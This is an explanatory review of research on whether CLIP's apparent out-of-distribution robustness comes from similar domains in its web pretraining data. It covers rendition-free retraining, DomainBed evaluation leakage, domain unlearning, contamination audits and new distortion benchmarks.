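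OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learns from at least 400 million captioned web images to give each image and its caption similar representations. It can then classify an image without further training by choosing the class name whose representation is closest to the image's.

### Training CLIP without drawings

CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet do. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of this ability comes from sketches and paintings in CLIP's training data. The paper distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contain copies or near-copies of test images, from domain contamination, where the training data contain other images in the same style.

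In 2023, several of the same researchers had removed near-copies of test images from a web collection, and CLIP still did well after training on the rest. This was weaker evidence of generalisation than it seemed, because the later study found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than 11 million, were renditions (drawings, paintings, clip art and other depictions with flat or simplified textures).

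To remove the whole domain, they took four steps:

1. They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M as natural, rendition or ambiguous. LAION-200M is a collection of about 200 million captioned web images without near-duplicates. An image counted as natural if it kept fine-grained textures, as photographs do.
2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images to recognise the domains. They set the thresholds so that, on validation data, 98% of the images assigned to a domain belonged to it.
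3. They applied the classifiers to all of LAION-200M. This gave LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They left out the other 64%, about which the classifiers were less sure.
4. They used the same classifiers to clean the test sets.

The test sets also mixed domains, so they had to be cleaned. At their ordinary thresholds, the classifiers placed about 10% of ImageNet-R, a standard test set of renditions, and 14% of DomainNet's paintings in the natural domain. The strict thresholds used for cleaning also discard many correct images, so the clean version of ImageNet-R keeps only 15,847 of 30,000 images.

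Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on random samples of it with 45, 30, 16 and 4 million images. They compared each model with one trained on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M. On the clean natural test sets, the models trained without renditions did about as well as the LAION-200M models or slightly better. On most of the clean rendition test sets, their accuracy was about 0.4 times that of the LAION-200M models, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million images.

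They also replaced 13 or 16 million LAION-Natural images with renditions, keeping the total the same. The table gives average accuracy over five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural, original | Renditions, original | Natural, clean | Renditions, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| With 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
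| With 16 million renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 23% of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on clean renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The original test sets understate the drop in accuracy on renditions because they include some photographs, which are easy for a model trained only on photographs.

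The random sample did almost as well as the mixtures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that 8% to 14% of the sample consists of renditions, and they suggest that its ambiguous images also helped. The true share of renditions may be higher, since 26% of the 19,000 random images they labelled by hand were renditions, close to the 23% in the first mixture.

The abstract's phrase "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" is too strong. CLIP trained without renditions still classified 17.8% of them correctly, far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did not control which objects appear in each collection. If the web shows some objects mainly as drawings, removing the drawings removes most images of those objects. This probably explains little of the drop in accuracy on renditions, since accuracy on natural images did not fall.

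The results also change how we should interpret a point above the line in plots of in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. At the same accuracy on ImageNet, the model trained on LAION-Natural matched ordinary CLIP on new photographs but did much worse on renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to drawings therefore came from drawings in its training data.

In further experiments that varied the mixture while keeping the total fixed, combined accuracy was highest with roughly equal numbers of natural images and renditions. The paper's text gives the best range as one to three natural images per rendition, but a caption gives it as one to three renditions per natural image. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to a fixed number of natural images, models with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Natural images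 therefore improved accuracy on renditions, but a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra natural images, so even a small percentage of renditions in a web collection matters.

### What fine-tuning adds

Developers often fine-tune CLIP on a benchmark's training domains, and recent methods for doing this score much higher on DomainBed than older ones. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked whether the improvement came from the methods or the pretraining. For each test image, they found the most similar image in LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. This similarity only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. Alignment was a much better predictor. It measures how close CLIP's representation of an image is to its representation of the correct class name before any fine-tuning.

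Teterwak and colleagues used alignment to split five DomainBed datasets in two. They first discarded the images with the lowest alignment, many of which had wrong labels, and those with the highest, which often contained the class name as text. The table gives average accuracy. CLIPood averages the parameters of the original and fine-tuned networks. MIRO keeps the network's features close to CLIP's, and MPA averages the parameters over the course of training.

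| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | Original datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| Standard training | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| Training that includes the test domains | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Standard fine-tuning made CLIP worse on average, so part of the newer methods' advantage comes from preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining. CLIPood's small lead over MIRO with MPA disappears on poorly aligned images.

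Teterwak and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that current methods mainly exploit pretraining and fail to learn new features that generalise. Their split puts images that are already difficult for CLIP into one group, the poorly aligned images, so the low accuracy on that group is partly a result of how it was selected. Even a model trained on the test domains scores 15 points lower on it. CLIPood also improved on unchanged CLIP by 9.0 points on the poorly aligned images and by 5.7 points on the others, where there was less room to improve.

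The performance gap between a method and a model trained on the test domains is better evidence. Terra Incognita distorts the average gap because every method does far worse than that model on it. On the other four datasets, CLIPood trails the model by only 0.4 points on well-aligned images but by 7.6 on poorly aligned ones.

### Two leaks in the DomainBed protocol

Pretraining also affected these benchmarks before CLIP. DomainBed usually starts from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that this pretraining leaks information about test domains that contain photographs.

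The main evidence compares linear probing, which keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only the last layer, with fine-tuning, which trains the whole network. Linear probing learns less from the training domains, so if it does better, the pretrained features must account for most of its performance. The table lists the results alongside a measure of how much each test domain's features differ from ImageNet's.

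| Test domain | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, photographs | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Linear probing won on photographs but lost badly on sketches. This agrees with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that ImageNet contains very few renditions. Training networks on only its natural images barely changed their performance on renditions. Testing on PACS sketches is therefore still close to testing on an unseen domain for a network pretrained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP.

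Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or using self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without class labels. With a self-supervised method called MoCo-v2, fine-tuning scored 57.3% on Office-Home and linear probing scored 43.4%, which they take as a sign of less leakage. This inference is doubtful, because features learned without labels may just be harder for a linear probe to use. The network has also still seen ImageNet's photographs, so the domain remains familiar even without the leaked labels.

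Model selection is the other way test information can leak. DomainBed forbids tuning on the test domain, but researchers can still use earlier test results to decide which range of settings to search. Yu and colleagues estimated the possible gain by choosing settings directly on test data. On three NICO++ domains (grass, outdoor and water), accuracy rose by 1.26 points when they chose settings for each domain separately, 0.84 points when they used the same settings for two domains, and 0.72 points when they used the same settings for all three. On DomainNet the gain was at most 0.82 points. These gains are small, but many published methods differ by no more than that.

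The protocol therefore uses self-supervised pretraining and, where a dataset has enough domains, tests each model on two domains at once. Settings still come from validation on the training domains. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets, with the rank among ten methods in brackets. SWAD averages a network's parameters over part of its training, while Fishr and SagNet are designed to find features or gradients shared across domains.

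| Method | Old protocol | New protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |
| Standard training | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
| IRM | 67.5 (9) | 65.5 (7) | 71.6 (7) |
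| MMD | 65.8 (10) | 65.9 (5) | 67.0 (10) |

RSC rose from seventh place to second, while Fishr and SagNet fell below standard training with the ResNet-50. SWAD came first every time. But with the vision transformer, the methods in second to seventh place are within 0.4 points of one another, so their order means little. MMD's rise to fifth place may be unrelated to leakage, because its old average includes a failed result of 23.4% on DomainNet, and Yu and colleagues changed its range of settings because training otherwise made no progress.

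They also compared these rankings with one from networks trained from scratch on the two largest datasets. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the old protocol and about 0.6 for each version of the new one. The difference is in the direction they expected, but with only ten methods, even 0.6 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Making CLIP forget a domain

Retraining CLIP without a domain takes a lot of computation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed about 8,000 hours on high-end processors for 28 fairly small models. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried two tests that require less computation.

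They first fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging one measure based on the images and one based on the class names. Fine-tuning helped less on more distant datasets (correlation −0.76). On the datasets furthest from ImageNet, every method that fine-tuned the whole network did worse than unchanged CLIP. But the correlation was −0.61 for the class names alone and only −0.10 for the images alone. The result therefore depends heavily on new classes, whereas domain generalisation normally keeps the classes the same.

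Their other test makes CLIP unlearn DomainNet. It uses DANN's gradient reversal to train CLIP's image encoder to represent DomainNet images in a way that is indistinguishable from random noise. The network also trains on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. The middle column of the table shows the effect of training on the captioned images alone.

| Test data | Original CLIP | Captioned images only | With unlearning |
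|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet, clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet, photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| DomainNet, quick drawings | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| Average of the 33 datasets | 51.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 |

Unlearning a domain is a poor substitute for never having trained on it. After unlearning, CLIP still recognised 45.5% of DomainNet's sketches. Its accuracy fell by less than one point on ImageNet-Sketch, another set of sketches, but by more than seven on DomainNet's photographs. The procedure seems to have made CLIP worse at recognising DomainNet's images in particular, without removing sketches as a domain. By contrast, leaving renditions out of the training data cut accuracy on them by more than half. Son and colleagues acknowledge that they used random noise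 as a compromise, because they could find hardly any real images that CLIP had certainly not seen.

They then fine-tuned the altered network on ImageNet with various methods. MIRO scored 74.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 69.8% for standard fine-tuning, but only 33.2% on ImageNet-R, compared with 52.6%. This would be expected if methods that stay close to the pretrained network depend on what that network can already recognise. Some of these methods also use a new final layer instead of CLIP's comparison of images with class names, which could account for part of the lower accuracy.

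Son and colleagues' own method, CLIP-DCA, reached 62.2% on ImageNet-R. It learns to recognise styles from 4,096 generated images in 512 styles, and trains the features used for classification to be uncorrelated with style. It led standard fine-tuning by 9.6 points, but this version also trained on the 595,000 captioned images, which standard fine-tuning did not use. With those images, standard fine-tuning reached 57.5%, which cuts the lead to 4.7 points. The generated styles could also bring back domains that the unlearning was meant to remove. Exposure to the styles alone does not explain the gain, though, since adding them without separating them from the classes raised average accuracy over the 33 datasets by only 0.1 points.

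### Audits for copies and tests on later data

Most audits in 2026 look for copies of test data, a narrower problem than the presence of test domains in the pretraining data. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) reports a search for test images in three web collections that found 15 copies among 25,417 images. Removing them changed the average retrieval score by at most 0.02 points. This leaves all the other images of the same kind in the training data, as did the earlier removal of near-copies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

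*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) covers 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In two of them, a statistical test suggested that the model had memorised the published order of the benchmark's examples, but only one of these results held up under further checks. The audit also found close neighbours of test images in collections of medical images, but no exact copies. The benchmark and the training data apparently came from similar sources.

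Some audits, by design, do not test whether a domain was present in the training data. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) describes a way to detect whether a model trained on particular examples. To test it on a medical model, the researchers compared radiology images from the training data with radiology images from another collection. Correctly identifying the second group as "not in the training data" does not show whether the model is familiar with radiology.

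Test data collected after a model's release cannot have been in its pretraining data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested forecasting models on data from 2026, collected after all the models had been trained. Pretrained models had their largest advantage over classical methods on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best had 28% less error. Earlier Wikipedia visits make up most of the pretraining data of the TimesFM family of models. TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places above a rival family on Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 places above it on other data. The evidence comes from time series and a single familiar domain, so other differences between the two families could have contributed. But it shows how a model can benefit from pretraining on a domain even when every test example is new.

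Familiarity with the test domain may matter less for tabular data. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that transfer between tables was no stronger when the pretraining and test data came from the same domain.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers can also invent a test domain instead of removing one from the training data. ImageNet-C, an older benchmark, adds blur, noise and similar distortions to ImageNet photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found web images with the same distortions, so for *LAION-C* they designed six that should be much rarer, such as rebuilding a picture using other pictures as small tiles. By one measure of distance between image features, LAION-C is about 70 from the LAION web images, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

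On average, the 58 vision models tested performed much worse on the new distortions than on the old ones. Yet the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. This is some of the strongest evidence that large models can handle unfamiliar inputs, and it is evidence against attributing all their robustness to overlap. However, it applies only to artificial distortions of photographs, and the models had trained on undistorted photographs of the same kinds of object.

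A domain can be present in the pretraining data and still cause trouble, as noisy images show. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that CLIP's features supported nearly perfect classification of clean handwritten digits. When noise was added, accuracy fell much further than it did for networks trained from scratch on the same clean digits. Rotation, which is more common in photographs, did much less harm. The researchers suspect that this kind of noise is very rare in CLIP's training data. Li and colleagues found noisy images on the web, but a few examples among hundreds of millions may have little effect on a model.

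### Does it work here, and does it generalise?

A hospital that wants accurate diagnoses has no reason to object if a network saw similar slides in pretraining. Yu and colleagues accept that anyone whose aim is high accuracy should use the strongest pretrained network available. The best way to test whether a model works at one hospital is to use a random sample of that hospital's recent slides, with correct labels and no restriction on pretraining. Similar slides in the pretraining data do not invalidate this test, but copies of the test slides would, because the hospital's future slides will not be copies. Checking for duplicates and using later test dates are therefore still useful.

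Domain generalisation concerns how well a model handles hospitals, scanners or styles that nobody has data from yet. To measure this, researchers have to control pretraining as well as training, for example by comparing equally large training sets that include or exclude a domain, or by testing on newly invented distortions. They also need several test domains, since one may be unusually easy. A drawback of these controlled experiments is that they often use smaller or weaker models than people would use in practice.

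Pretraining on web images helps little where the web has few relevant examples. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested small networks that recognise faults in motors from vibration and sound. Under operating conditions missing from the training data, the networks reached 69.9% accuracy with standard training and 78.2% with the best specialised method. Networks trained on those conditions reached 99.9%.

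The two questions can have different answers for the same model. In Teterwak and colleagues' tests, CLIP without any fine-tuning was 97.0% accurate on PACS, compared with 97.2% for a model trained on the PACS test domains. A developer who needs to sort drawings and photographs into the seven PACS classes could use CLIP as it is. On the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita, CLIP was 33.2% accurate, compared with 92.4% for a model trained on the test locations, so an ecologist who chose CLIP for its PACS score would be misled.
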